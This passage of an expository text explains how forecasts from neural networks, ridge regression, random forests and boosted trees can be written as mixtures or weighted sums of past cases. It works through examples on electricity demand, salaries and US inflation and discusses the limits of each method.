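| Q | (4, 0) | 19,600 | 0.6 |
| R | (0, 4) | 21,600 | 0.3 |

The weights reproduce tomorrow's representation, since 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. They also reproduce the forecast, since 1,760 + 11,760 + 6,480 = 20,000. If a single linear layer produces all 24 hourly values, the same weights work for every hour.

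The weights average the network's forecasts for the three days, not the demand that followed, so the engineer also needs to see the recorded outcomes.

The step from representation to forecast is not always linear. A classifier usually ends by converting scores into probabilities, so the weights carry over to the scores but not to the probabilities. Many forecasting models standardise each window at the start and undo the scaling at the end. The weights then apply to the standardised forecasts, and a mixture of days with very different levels of demand will not match the model's forecast in megawatts.

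### The residual

All mixtures of P, Q and R fall within a triangle with the three days at its corners. A day with the representation (4, 4) lies outside it. The closest mixture is half Q and half R, at (2, 2), which gives 20,600 megawatts, while the network forecasts 23,600. Crabbé and colleagues call the remaining distance ‖h − ĥ‖ the *corpus residual*. Here it is about 2.8, so the engineer knows that no mixture of the days in her corpus matches the network's representation of this day.

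The mixture's forecast can differ from the network's by at most the residual times the largest change in the forecast that one unit of movement can cause. In the example, that largest change is √(500² + 1,000²), or about 1,118 megawatts per unit, so the gap could be at most about 3,160 megawatts. The actual gap was 3,000 megawatts.

A large residual does not always come with a gap, though. The nearest mixture to a day at (6, −1) is day Q alone, and both days get a forecast of 19,600, yet the residual is 2.2. The two days differ inside the network in ways that cancel out in the last step. A representation can hold information that does not affect the output, so some of the distance between two cases may be irrelevant to the forecast. There is more room for such differences when the representation is larger relative to the output.

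The residual stays large when nothing in the corpus fits, unlike the rescaled scores in the Mérida study. But its units are arbitrary, so to judge whether 2.8 is large, an engineer would need to compare it with the residuals of ordinary days left out of the corpus.

### Which features of a past case matter

A weight of 0.6 on day Q does not reveal what it is about Q that resembles tomorrow. Crabbé and colleagues answer this with *integrated Jacobians*. They start from a baseline input x⁰, such as an average week, and move in a straight line from it to the past case. At each point on the way they measure how fast the representation changes with each input feature, and they add up the changes. For feature i of case c the total is

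j_i = (x_i^c − x_i⁰) × ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂x_i) dt,

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the past case. The result is a list of numbers as long as the representation. To reduce it to one number, they measure how far it points along the line from the baseline's representation h⁰ to the present one:

p_i = ⟨h − h⁰, j_i⟩ / ‖h − h⁰‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. A positive value means that the feature moves the past case in the same direction as tomorrow, and a negative value means that it moves the case the opposite way. If the mixture is exact, the values for all features of all cases, multiplied by the cases' weights, add up to one. The engineer might learn, for example, that the freezing Tuesday evening before day Q accounts for a quarter of what sets tomorrow apart from the baseline.

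How much credit each input gets depends on the baseline. Crabbé and colleagues used a black image for pictures of digits and an average patient for medical records. For electricity, an average January week and an average week of the year are both reasonable choices. An ordinary January temperature gets no credit with the January baseline, because it does not differ from that baseline, but may get most of the credit with the yearly one.

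To test the scores, Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in each of 500 corpus images and measured how much the residual grew for 100 new images. When they removed only a few pixels, the residual grew considerably more than when they chose the pixels by Integrated Gradients, an established feature attribution method, but the two methods did equally well when they removed many. The test favours the new method because it is based on the representation, whereas Integrated Gradients measures effects on the output.

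### The experiments of 2021

Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures mainly outside forecasting. One network predicted deaths from prostate cancer using American patient records, and another recognised handwritten digits in the MNIST collection of 70,000 images. The corpus held 100 patients for the first network and 1,000 images for the second, drawn at random from the training data. They scored the mixtures with R², which is 1 when a mixture reproduces the network's numbers perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing their average.

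With about five cases, SimplEx came close to 1 on both tasks, for the representation and the output. When Crabbé and colleagues averaged plain neighbours instead, the results improved with the first few, then got steadily worse because the later neighbours had little to do with the case in question. Weighting neighbours by the inverse of their distance did not prevent this. SimplEx can give irrelevant cases a weight near zero, so extra cases do not worsen its results. This matters for anyone who shows a fixed number of precedents, since the right number may be two for one forecast and eight for another.

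The comparison favoured SimplEx because it chooses its weights to minimise the distance to the representation, which is the error the first of the two scores measures. Its good score shows that mixtures of a few cases can approximate the network's representation, which was not obvious in advance. It doesn't show that the network arrives at its output by comparing cases.

A third competitor, the *representer theorem*, failed completely, scoring about −7 on the digits and −66 million on the cancer data. The theorem writes a network's output as a sum over its training examples, provided that training penalised large coefficients. Crabbé and colleagues give two likely reasons for the failure. The theorem requires the whole training set, and they had used only the corpus. It also assumes that training stopped exactly where no small adjustment would reduce the error, which rarely happens with deep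 networks. The size of the penalty probably explains the difference between the two scores. The penalty was 0.1 for the digits and 0.00001 for the cancer data, and the formula divides by twice the penalty, so it multiplied any error by 5 for the digits and by 50,000 for the cancer data. The failure is therefore weak evidence against using the theorem on a full training set.

The one forecasting experiment used artificial data. Crabbé and colleagues generated 10,000 series from the rule

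x_t = 0.7 x_(t−1) + 0.25 x_(t−2) + noise,

known as an AR(2) process because each value depends on the previous two. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next value, and it did as well as the noise allowed. SimplEx again reproduced the representation and the forecast better than plain neighbours did, and more consistently over five runs. But the best possible forecast for these series depends only on the last two values. An analyst could have found good precedents by matching those two values and ignoring the network. The experiment shows that the method works on a forecaster, but not that it improves on a raw search.

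Crabbé and colleagues also used the residual to detect unfamiliar cases. With a network trained on American patients and a corpus of Americans, they mixed 100 new American patients with 100 British ones and sorted all 200 by residual. The British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease, tended to come first, and did so more reliably than when sorted by distance to an average of seven neighbours. No method separated the groups perfectly, since some of the Americans resembled the British patients. Sorting by residual also outperformed the other methods on time series, where the unfamiliar series came from the same rule with the sign of 0.7 reversed, which makes them oscillate. Plain neighbours did about as well at spotting handwritten letters among digits.

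The residual may be the most useful part of the method for the engineer. If it is high on a January morning, the network's internal state is unlike any mixture of the days she has on file, and she can be more careful with the forecast before she looks at any precedents. A low residual is less informative, because the residual can stay low after a structural break that does not appear in the inputs.

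### Who chose the corpus

SimplEx lets the user choose the corpus, and the cases in it need not be training data. Crabbé and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a doctor can ask for an explanation in terms of patients she knows, and because outsiders often have no access to the training set. (Ten clinicians who saw an example were divided on whether the choice mattered.)

The choice of corpus can affect whether a doctor trusts a prediction. A network trained on Americans wrongly predicted a British patient's outcome, and Crabbé and colleagues explained that same prediction with two different corpora. With a corpus of 1,000 American patients, everyone in the resulting mixture had very similar features and the network had been right about all of them, so an American doctor would have found the prediction convincing. With a corpus of 1,000 British patients, the network had also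 been wrong about the most important match, so a British doctor would have had doubts.

Crabbé and colleagues argue that only the British corpus matters here, since the patient is British and similar patients in two countries can have different outcomes. That seems right, but it relies on knowing which group the patient belongs to, and a forecaster often has no such label. An engineer explaining a forecast for 2026 could use winters from before or after many homes installed heat pumps, and someone who wanted to defend the forecast could try both and show whichever makes it look better. Crabbé and colleagues also chose their two patients from among the network's mistakes, so these examples don't show how often the British corpus casts doubt on correct predictions. We would need to know that to judge the method as a way to detect errors.

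The British corpus also shows why a large weight is not evidence that a case influenced the network. The network was not trained on any of those patients, so they could not have affected it, yet their weights still added up to one. Even for training cases, the weights are calculated after training and ignore the recorded outcomes, unlike weights from a regression fitted to the last layer. In a further test on digits, Crabbé and colleagues selected the most helpful training images using influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example. Mixtures of these images reproduced the representation poorly.

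The weights may not be unique. Suppose a past day S has a representation halfway between those of P and Q. A present day made up of 75% P and 25% Q is then also 50% P and 50% S. Both mixtures fit perfectly, but only the first uses Q as a precedent. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no case in the corpus is redundant in this way, which limits the corpus to one case more than there are numbers in the representation. Their cancer and digit networks had representations of 50 numbers, so the guarantee covers at most 51 cases, but their corpora had 100 and 1,000. The search procedure determines which of several equally good mixtures a user sees. The report to the engineer should therefore not treat a weight of zero as proof that a day is irrelevant.

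### What counts as close

Distances in a representation depend on the scale of each number in it, and the forecasts do not determine that scale. Suppose one past day differs from tomorrow only by 1 in the first number, and another only by 2 in the second. The first day is nearer. Multiplying the first number by ten for every day, and dividing its coefficient in the last layer by ten, leaves every forecast the same but makes the second day nearer. Multiplying each number by its coefficient before comparing days, as in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, removes this particular problem.

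Rescaling affects SimplEx less than it affects plain neighbours. A mixture that fits exactly still fits after any rescaling, because the same weights work in the new units. For a day outside the triangle, rescaling changes the size of the residual and can change the best mixture.

Separately trained networks can differ by much more than their units. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes classifiers and language models. Under mild conditions, two such models with identical output probabilities have the same representation up to a reversible linear change, which can stretch or skew distances. However, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs. When the outputs are only nearly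 identical, Nielsen and colleagues prove that the representations can be quite different. They found such differences among image classifiers with similar accuracy, although wider networks tended to agree more in tests on artificial data. Their theorem does not cover a network that outputs a demand figure, but there is no obvious reason why forecasting models should be safer. An engineer who retrains her network may get almost the same forecast but different past cases to explain it.

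The choice of layer within a network affects which neighbours are found. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (Pandey, Neog and Jajoo, 2025) tests which features of a series a linear formula can recover from each layer of Chronos and MOMENT, two time-series foundation models. Trends, jumps in level and dependence on the previous value were mostly recoverable by the second layer. Changes in variance became clearer in deeper layers, while cycles and distortions of timing were hard to recover from any layer. Neighbours from an early layer are therefore likely to share a trend, and those from a late layer may also share a change in variance. Neither is sure to share a cycle, which is a problem for forecasting electricity demand, which follows daily and weekly cycles.

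Models also differ in how well their representations separate different kinds of window. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, generated windows with a jump in level, a change in variance, a trend or none of these, and gradually weakened the effect. The four types stayed distinguishable longest in representations from Chronos-2, followed by those from MOMENT. With a third model, TOTEM, windows with a jump soon became hard to tell from windows without one. If TOTEM made the forecast, a quiet week could be a close neighbour of a week with a moderate jump in demand. The quiet week would be a poor precedent, but its closeness might accurately reflect what the model can distinguish.

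One strong pattern, such as the season, can dominate the distances between a model's representations. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026) examined the small version of Aurora, a foundation model for weather, on 2005 data for the United States. The direction in which Aurora's representations varied most accounted for 24% of the variance and separated winter from summer. Storm days did not form a group, so the nearest neighbours of a hurricane day may be other days in the same season rather than other hurricanes. The evidence is limited because there were only 17 storm days and the analysis averaged over the whole region, which could hide a storm in one corner.

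An analyst can add back what the representation leaves out. *GNA* (2026), a forecaster that retrieves past windows, combines its learned ranking with similarity in general conditions, known cycles and the calendar, because a learned representation can miss the level of the series or the time of day. These additions may well produce better precedents, but each one makes the precedents a less accurate description of what the network does. *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for Weather and Climate Data* (2026) instead describes a workbench that keeps several representations of the same data side by side, so that a user can see whether a match depends on the model.

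All these methods need access to the representation, which a company that sells forecasts over the internet may not provide. The representation also needs to be stable, because if small measurement errors move it a long way, they can change which past days are nearest. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, measured how far MOMENT's representation moved when they slightly disturbed its input. Relative to the size of the disturbance, it moved about 0.008 on weather data and 0.37 on data from electricity transformers, though part of that difference may come from the units of the two datasets. When a foundation model produces only representations, an analyst can still look for neighbours or mixtures, as Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) showed in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*. The weights then describe the representation alone, and a forecaster built on top of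 it may use only part of what it contains.

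## Writing a forecast as a weighted sum of past outcomes

The two-neighbour forecast of Nottingham's temperature was a sum of two past temperatures, each multiplied by a half. Many models that nobody designed to compare cases also produce forecasts that equal such a sum. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, show how to find the multipliers for linear regression, kernel regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. For a new case,

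forecast = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + … + w_N y_N,

where y_i is the outcome of past case i, w_i is its observation weight, and N is the number of training cases. Unlike SimplEx weights, observation weights multiply what actually happened.

The New England engineer could therefore get a list of past days showing how many megawatts each contributes to tomorrow's forecast, and the contributions would add up to exactly the 20,000 megawatts forecast.

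### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Put the past inputs in a table X, with a row for each case and a column for each input, and the past outcomes in a list y. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ (y_i − x_i β)² + λ Σ β_p²,

where x_i is row i of the table and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero this is ordinary least squares. The textbook solution is

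β = (X′X + λI)⁻¹ X′y.

Here X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 marks the matrix version of division.

To bring out the comparison between cases, start from the identity

(X′X + λI) X′ = X′ (XX′ + λI),

which holds because both sides multiply out to X′XX′ + λX′. Dividing by the bracket on each side gives

(X′X + λI)⁻¹ X′ = X′ (XX′ + λI)⁻¹.

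The forecast for a new row of inputs X_new is X_new β, so it equals wy with

w = X_new X′ (XX′ + λI)⁻¹.

The outcomes y do not appear in w. The inputs and λ determine all the weights, and the forecast is then a plain sum.

The first part, X_new X′, has one number for each past case. To get it, we multiply each of the case's inputs by the matching new input and add up the products, so the number is large when the two sets of inputs point the same way. The second part contains the same comparison for every pair of past cases, and dividing by it corrects for repetition. If the record holds ten almost identical cold Wednesdays, each gets roughly a tenth of the weight that one would get alone.

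Least squares also corrects for repetition among the inputs. When two inputs are highly correlated, such as readings from neighbouring thermometers, comparing raw inputs counts the same information twice, as Goulet Coulombe (2025) points out in *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism*. The regression in effect converts the inputs into uncorrelated ones before it compares cases. Changing an input's units can reorder the neighbours in a plain distance search, but it does not change the least-squares weights as long as cases outnumber inputs.

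### A forecast worked by hand

This example has one input and no intercept, the constant that a regression normally includes. The past pairs of input and outcome are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), the new input is 4, and the penalty λ is zero. With no penalty and more cases than inputs, XX′ has no ordinary inverse, so we use the equivalent form X_new (X′X)⁻¹X′. Each past case's weight is the new input times that case's input, divided by the sum of the squared past inputs, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14.

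| Past input | Past outcome | Weight | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4/14 = 0.286 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 3 | 8/14 = 0.571 | 1.714 |
| 3 | 7 | 12/14 = 0.857 | 6.000 |

The last column adds up to 8.286. The usual calculation gives the same number, since the slope is (1×2 + 2×3 + 3×7)/14 = 29/14, and 29/14 times 4 is 8.286.

The weights add up to 1.714 rather than 1, so the forecast is not an average of past outcomes. The new input is larger than any past one, and the model extends its line beyond them. For a new input of 2, the weights would add up to 0.857.

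Adding an intercept changes the weights on the same three pairs to −0.667, 0.333 and 1.333, and the forecast is 9. These weights add up to one, as they must for any new input. If every past outcome had been 5, the regression would forecast 5 everywhere, which is possible only if the weights add up to one. The model extrapolates just as far as before, but the extrapolation now shows up as a negative weight.

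### Contributions and four summaries

The last column of the table gives each case's *contribution*, which is its weight times its outcome. A case with a large weight can still matter little if its outcome was unremarkable. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues give the example of calm economic periods, when outcomes stayed close to their long-run average.

Outcomes have to be measured from their average for a past day's contribution to show whether it raises or lowers the forecast. With raw outcomes, every day with a positive weight contributes a positive amount. Suppose average peak demand is 17,000 megawatts and a mild day with a peak of 15,000 gets a weight of 0.1. Its raw contribution is 1,500 megawatts, which looks like support for a high forecast. Measured from the average, its contribution is −200 megawatts, so the day pulls the forecast down. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues plot contributions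 as deviations for this reason.

They also treat the list of weights as a portfolio, in which the forecaster has invested in past outcomes, and borrow four summaries from finance. Here are their values in the worked example:

| Summary | Definition | No intercept | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Share of the total absolute weight held by the largest weights (here, the largest one) | 0.50 | 0.57 |
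| Short position | Sum of the negative weights | 0 | −0.67 |
| Leverage | Sum of all the weights | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| Turnover | Sum of the absolute changes in the weights from one forecast to the next (here, if the next input is 5) | 0.43 | 1.00 |

With hundreds of cases, concentration usually means the share of the weight held by the top few per cent. If the top 5% of cases hold half the weight, the forecast depends heavily on a small number of events. If they hold 5% of the weight, all the weights are equal in size. When the weights are also all positive and add up to one, the forecast is the historical average.

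A short position, or negative weight, means that a past outcome counts in reverse. In *LGB+*, for example, a forecast of American housing starts for September 2022, when mortgage rates had roughly doubled in under a year, puts negative weights on quarters around 1983, when falling rates revived building. This is risky because opposite conditions may not have opposite effects. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues warn that a model might forecast absurdly high inflation in a rapid recovery just because inflation fell so far in 2008.

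Turnover in the weights helps check whether a forecast is plausible. If the forecast relied on the late 1970s last quarter and relies on 1997 this quarter, the shift needs an explanation unless conditions changed that fast.

Leverage is the easiest to misread because it depends on how the model handles the intercept. For least squares with an unpenalised intercept, the weights sum to exactly one both within and outside the training sample, as the argument with outcomes of 5 shows. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that in models with an intercept the sum can vary outside the training sample, which is not right for this case. Their later results agree with the argument. Slides by Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026), also titled *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, list three linear regression forecasts made around the Great Recession, all with leverage of 1.00. The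 short position grows from −0.93 to −3.51 across them, so an analyst who looked only at leverage would have missed how much the forecasts relied on reversed outcomes.

The software package macroforecast adds *gross leverage*, the sum of the absolute weights. It is 1.71 without the intercept and 2.33 with it, so it shows the extrapolation in both versions of the example.

### A large weight does not mean a close match

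Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe observation weights as proximity scores. For linear models this is misleading. Go back to one input with no intercept, let the past inputs be 3, 4 and 10, and let the new input again be 4. The squares add up to 125, so the weights are

- 4 × 3/125 = 0.096 for the case at 3
- 4 × 4/125 = 0.128 for the case at 4
- 4 × 10/125 = 0.32 for the case at 10.

The case identical to the present gets a weight of 0.128, and the most distant case gets two and a half times as much. Because the line has to pass through the origin, a point far from the origin affects its slope more than a point close to it. The weight measures how much a case's outcome moves the line at the new input.

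Goulet Coulombe gives the general formula. After the regression has made the inputs uncorrelated, each weight is the length of the new case's input vector, times the length of the past case's, times the cosine of the angle between them. Only the cosine measures similarity of direction. An unusual past case has a long vector, which makes its weight larger for a given angle. Using the cosine alone would not fix the problem in the example, because with a single positive input all three cases point the same way and score 1.

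With an intercept, the weights become 0.488, 0.430 and 0.081. The distant case drops to last place, but the identical case still comes second, behind the case at 3. An engineer who wants to know which past days were most like tomorrow should look at the inputs, or at the distances between them. The weights are useful for working out how many megawatts each past day contributed to the forecast.

### Kernel ridge regression

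Kernel ridge regression fits curves instead of straight lines by replacing the comparison between cases. In place of multiplying inputs and adding up the products, it uses a function K(a, b), called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards zero with distance. The weights have the same form as before,

w = K_new (K + λI)⁻¹,

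where K_new compares the new case with each past case and K compares the past cases with one another.

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.1, this kernel gives the past inputs 3, 4 and 10 weights of about 0.07, 0.87 and 0 for a new input of 4, so the identical case now gets most of the weight and the distant one almost none. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly similarity fades, so it also affects how concentrated the weights are. When an analyst reports that a forecast rests on two or three episodes, this may be partly due to a setting that the software chose by testing candidates on held-out data (cross-validation).

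### Random forests

A regression tree sorts cases into groups called leaves by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is below −5 °C. Its forecast for a new case is the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. A random forest averages the forecasts of many trees. Each tree is built from a random resample of the training cases, with a random subset of the inputs available for each question.

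The weights follow directly. In each tree, every training case that shares the new case's leaf gets one divided by the number of cases in the leaf, and all others get zero. Averaging over the trees gives the observation weights. Suppose a forest has two trees. In the first, tomorrow lands in a leaf with four past days, and in the second with two, one of which was also among the four. That day's weight is (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.375. The other three days from the first leaf get 0.125 each, and the remaining day from the second gets 0.25. (If a resample includes a day twice, the day counts twice in that tree.)

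A forest's weights are never negative and always add up to one. It therefore has no short position and a leverage of exactly one, and it can never forecast demand above the highest level in its training data. It is the closest of these models to nearest neighbours, but it learns from the outcomes which inputs should count towards similarity.

*Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts* (Koster and Krüger, 2024) gives an example of such weights from German survey data on salaries. For a 47-year-old man who lived alone and worked in finance, the forest predicted a 2019 salary of €84,705. It spread its weight over 171 earlier survey responses, and the five largest weights added up to 0.47. Three of those five responses came from the man himself in earlier years and held 58% of the five's combined weight. Using someone's own past responses is a sensible way to predict his salary, but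 it means that the five precedents come from only three people.

Koster and Krüger also tried forecasting from only the largest weights, rescaled to add up to one. With five cases, the prediction for this man was €84,184, almost the same as before, and he earned €83,279. Across 18 datasets, keeping 20 cases gave about the same median accuracy as the full forest for forecasts of the whole range of outcomes. The five cases carry less than half of the weight in the full forest, so they only partly explain its forecast, and the close agreement is partly luck. But if a forecaster uses the shortened version as the forecast itself, the listed cases and their weights explain it completely.

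### Boosting

Boosting also combines trees, but it builds them in sequence, and each tree predicts the errors left by the earlier ones. This makes the weights harder to recover. *AXIL* (Additive eXplanations with Instance Loadings; Geertsema and Lu, 2023) gives a method for recovering them.

The method starts from the average outcome, which gives each of the N cases a weight of 1/N. A new tree then adds the average remaining error in the case's leaf, multiplied by a learning rate ν that keeps each step small. An error is an outcome minus a forecast. Since the forecast so far is a weighted sum of outcomes, the error is one too, and so is any average of errors. In matrix form,

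K_t = K_(t−1) + ν W_t (I − K_(t−1)),

where row i of K_t contains the weights for case i after t trees, and W_t replaces each value with the average for its leaf.

Geertsema and Lu give an example with four cases, two trees and a learning rate of one half. Let the outcomes be 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first tree puts cases 1 and 2 in one leaf and cases 3 and 4 in the other. The second tree pairs 1 with 3, and 2 with 4. The forecast for case 1 develops as follows:

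| Stage | Weights on cases 1, 2, 3, 4 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.50 |
| After the first tree | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 2.00 |
| After the second tree | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 1.75 |

Cases 2 and 3 each share one leaf with case 1 and get equal weights. Case 4 never shares a leaf with case 1, so its weight is zero.

If the learning rate had been 1, the final weights would have been 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. Case 4's weight would be negative because the second tree corrects case 1 using the error on case 3, which is case 3's outcome minus an average that includes case 4. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that negative weights are almost negligible at the small learning rates forecasters normally use.

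A full table of weights for a million cases would need 8 terabytes. Instead of building this table, Geertsema and Lu work backwards through the trees for one forecast at a time. With 100 trees and ten million training cases, they computed the weights for ten forecasts in about two minutes. The decomposition requires a model trained on squared errors. It does not hold for boosting that minimises absolute errors, because that method uses only the sign of each error. When each tree uses a random part of the data, the calculation also needs a record of which cases each tree used, and the LightGBM software does not provide one.

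The hybrid method in *LGB+* alternates blocks of trees with small linear regressions. The forecast is the sum of a linear part and a tree part, so each past observation's weight has the same two parts. An analyst can therefore see whether a past quarter matters because it falls in the same leaves as the present one or because it helped to set a regression slope. This distinction is useful because only the tree part depends on cases sharing leaves, while the linear part can give a distant case a large weight, as in the example with an input of 10.

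### Neural networks

Networks that forecast a quantity usually have a linear last layer, which SimplEx also requires. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues hold everything below that layer fixed and run a ridge regression of the past outcomes on the network's representations of all the training cases. The ridge formula, with representations in place of inputs, then gives the weights on past outcomes.

This auxiliary regression and the network's own last layer would give the same fitted values if there were no penalty and training continued until no change to the last layer could reduce the squared error. In practice, builders stop training early and use other methods to prevent overfitting, so the coefficients differ. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues try a range of values for λ and keep the one whose forecasts come closest to the network's. They report that the regression always reproduced the forecasts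 with more than 99% accuracy and that the search took less than two seconds. Because separately trained networks differ, they average the weights on past outcomes over 30 networks.

The auxiliary regression does not require the network's own training to have reached an optimum, because it fits a new last layer that is at its optimum by construction. The representer theorem, which failed badly in the tests by Crabbé and colleagues, does have that requirement.

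Reproducing the forecast supports the weights less strongly than the 99% figure suggests, because many different sets of weights give the same forecast. In the worked example, weights of 0, 0 and 1.184 also give 8.286. A match over many different forecasts is better evidence, because it suggests that the regression and the network have nearly the same last-layer coefficients. But gradual training could have reached those coefficients with the past cases contributing in different proportions.

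### Probabilities

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as the chance that demand will exceed 22,000 megawatts. A random forest's probability forecast is still a weighted sum of past outcomes. Each outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the forecast is the total weight of the cases in which it happened. Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, use this for the direction of bond returns.

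Most other models first compute a score that can take any value, then convert it to a probability p between 0 and 1. The score is usually the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For regressions and networks trained this way, no formula separates the outcomes from the inputs, so there are no observation weights to extract. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues instead fit a model that gives every past case its own coefficient. Each case contributes its coefficient times its similarity to the present, and the contributions add up to the log-odds.

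Contributions to the log-odds no longer add up in the same way when converted into probabilities. Suppose two past cases each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from a probability of 50%. The first raises it to 88% and the second to 98%. The first case seems to add 38 percentage points and the second only 10, though they contribute equally to the log-odds, and reversing their order would swap the numbers. So in a chart that builds up a recession probability year by year, each year's apparent importance depends on the years before it. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues still report probabilities because readers are used to them, and say that the distortion was not a serious problem in their applications.

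Boosted trees trained on log-odds have no exact weights either. Rosaler and colleagues called the problem unsolved, and Geertsema and Lu have since shown that it arises before the model adds its first tree. The model starts from the log-odds of the overall frequency, which is −0.69 if one case in three is positive and +0.69 if two are. Any of the three could be the positive case, so a weighted sum would have to give them equal weights. Two positives would then have to give twice the score of one, but +0.69 is not twice −0.69.

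### What "exact" covers

For ridge regression with a fixed λ, the weights are exact in a strong sense. If the third outcome in the worked example had been 8 instead of 7, its weight implies that the forecast would rise by 0.857, to 9.143. Refitting the model gives exactly that. (In practice, forecasters often choose λ by cross-validation, which uses the outcomes, so a changed outcome could also change λ.)

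For trees, the same holds only if the questions that define the leaves stay fixed, but those questions depend on the outcomes. In the boosting example, case 4 has no weight in the forecast for case 1, but with a different outcome for case 4, the trees might have grouped the cases differently. Geertsema and Lu state this condition and say that their weights do not measure the effect of removing a case and retraining.

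The calculation treats a neural network's hidden layers as fixed, though they contain most of what the network learned. The engineer's network may have learned to respond to wind chill mainly from one severe winter. Days from that winter could have tiny weights in tomorrow's forecast, even though the network would have represented every day, including tomorrow, differently without them. Geertsema and Lu prove that for a broad class of ordinary networks, no fixed set of weights can reproduce the forecast for every possible set of past outcomes. Changing one outcome changes both the hidden layers and the last layer. The forecast depends on the product of the two, so it does not change in proportion to the outcome, as a weighted sum would.

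This does not contradict the auxiliary regression, which adds up correctly once the representation is fixed. The engineer can fairly say that the weights show how the past days' outcomes combine, given how the network represents those days, but not that those days produced the forecast. Geertsema and Lu suggest a broader measure for networks, the rate at which the forecast changes when a past outcome changes slightly, counting the change's full effect on training. They leave open how accurate this measure would be for larger changes.

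Even in the simplest model, a case's contribution to the forecast differs from the effect of including that case. The pair (3, 7) contributes 6.0 of the 8.286, but refitting the model without it would lower the forecast by only 1.9, to 6.4.

The weights are also estimates, and a somewhat different sample would have given different ones. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues list confidence bands for the weights as future work. Until these exist, a small difference in weight between two past episodes is a poor reason to call one the better precedent.

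### A few hundred dated cases

The method works best when there are few cases and people remember them. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use 252 quarters of American data, with 1,732 inputs built from 245 economic variables by adding past values and moving averages. An explanation by inputs would have to divide the forecast among 1,732 overlapping numbers, and it makes little sense to ask what happens when one changes while the rest stay fixed. An explanation by cases has at most 252 entries, in chronological order. An analyst can plot them as a line, average neighbouring quarters to smooth out noise, and see a peak at 1974. Because she knows about the oil embargo, she can judge whether 1974 is a reasonable guide to the present.

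In a large anonymous dataset, the past cases have no history that a reader would recognise. Rosaler and colleagues trained a forest to estimate corporate bond prices and found that closely reproducing a forecast took about 500 of the 7,500 training trades on average, which is too many for anyone to read as a story. With millions of cases, the weights would still be correct, but a reader would learn even less from them.

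The weights can still help judge how reliable a forecast is. Rosaler and colleagues used them to average the model's errors on the training trades behind each forecast. This weighted error was twice the training-set average for one bond whose price the model got badly wrong, and less than half that average for one it got right. Across the test data, forecasts with a higher weighted error tended to be less accurate. The engineer could calculate the same warning for tomorrow's forecast without having to examine any of the past days individually.

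Her own data fall between the two extremes. Ten years of hourly demand contain tens of thousands of overlapping cases, far too many to inspect. But each case has a date, so she could group them into a few dozen cold snaps, heatwaves and holidays and have macroforecast add up the weights in each group. She would have to choose where each episode starts and ends, and if she split one cold snap in two, each part would look about half as important.

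## What the weights showed in inflation and recession forecasts

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues applied observation weights to forecasts of US inflation, growth and unemployment around the Great Recession of 2007–2009 and the pandemic.

To forecast the pandemic years, they fitted seven models to quarterly data from 1961 to 2019, using the 1,732 inputs described above. Because the training data ended in 2019, a forecast for 2022 could give weight to the oil crises of the 1970s but not to the inflation of 2021. Five of the models were ridge regression, kernel ridge regression, a random forest, boosted trees and an ordinary neural network. The sixth, a factor model, is a linear regression on recent values of the target and four indices that summarise the other variables. The seventh, used only for inflation, is a structured network with separate parts for expected inflation, spare capacity in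 the economy and commodity prices.

### One analogy, right and then wrong

The boosted trees forecast the fall in inflation in the second quarter of 2020 (2020Q2) very accurately, although their inputs covered only the first weeks of the pandemic. The quarters that stood out in the weights were 2008Q4 and 2009Q1, the worst quarters of the Great Recession, and 2015Q1, during Europe's debt crisis. An economist would probably have found that list reasonable in April 2020.

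For 2020Q3 the models again gave heavy weight to the Great Recession, especially 2008Q4, when oil prices had also collapsed. This time inflation came in at 4.5%, and all seven forecasts were too low, some as low as −5%. The analogy was no less sensible than it had been a quarter earlier. Output and share prices had fallen sharply, as in 2008, but inflation soon rose again.

The weights show that different past quarters contributed to the errors in different models. The ordinary network put a weight of more than 0.2 on 2009Q1 and almost 0.1 on 2001Q4. Its weights added up to 3.18, so it magnified the past values it drew on. In ridge regression and the structured network, part of the error came from negative weights on the late 1970s. These models in effect treated early 2020 as the opposite of that period, so the high inflation of the 1970s lowered their forecasts.

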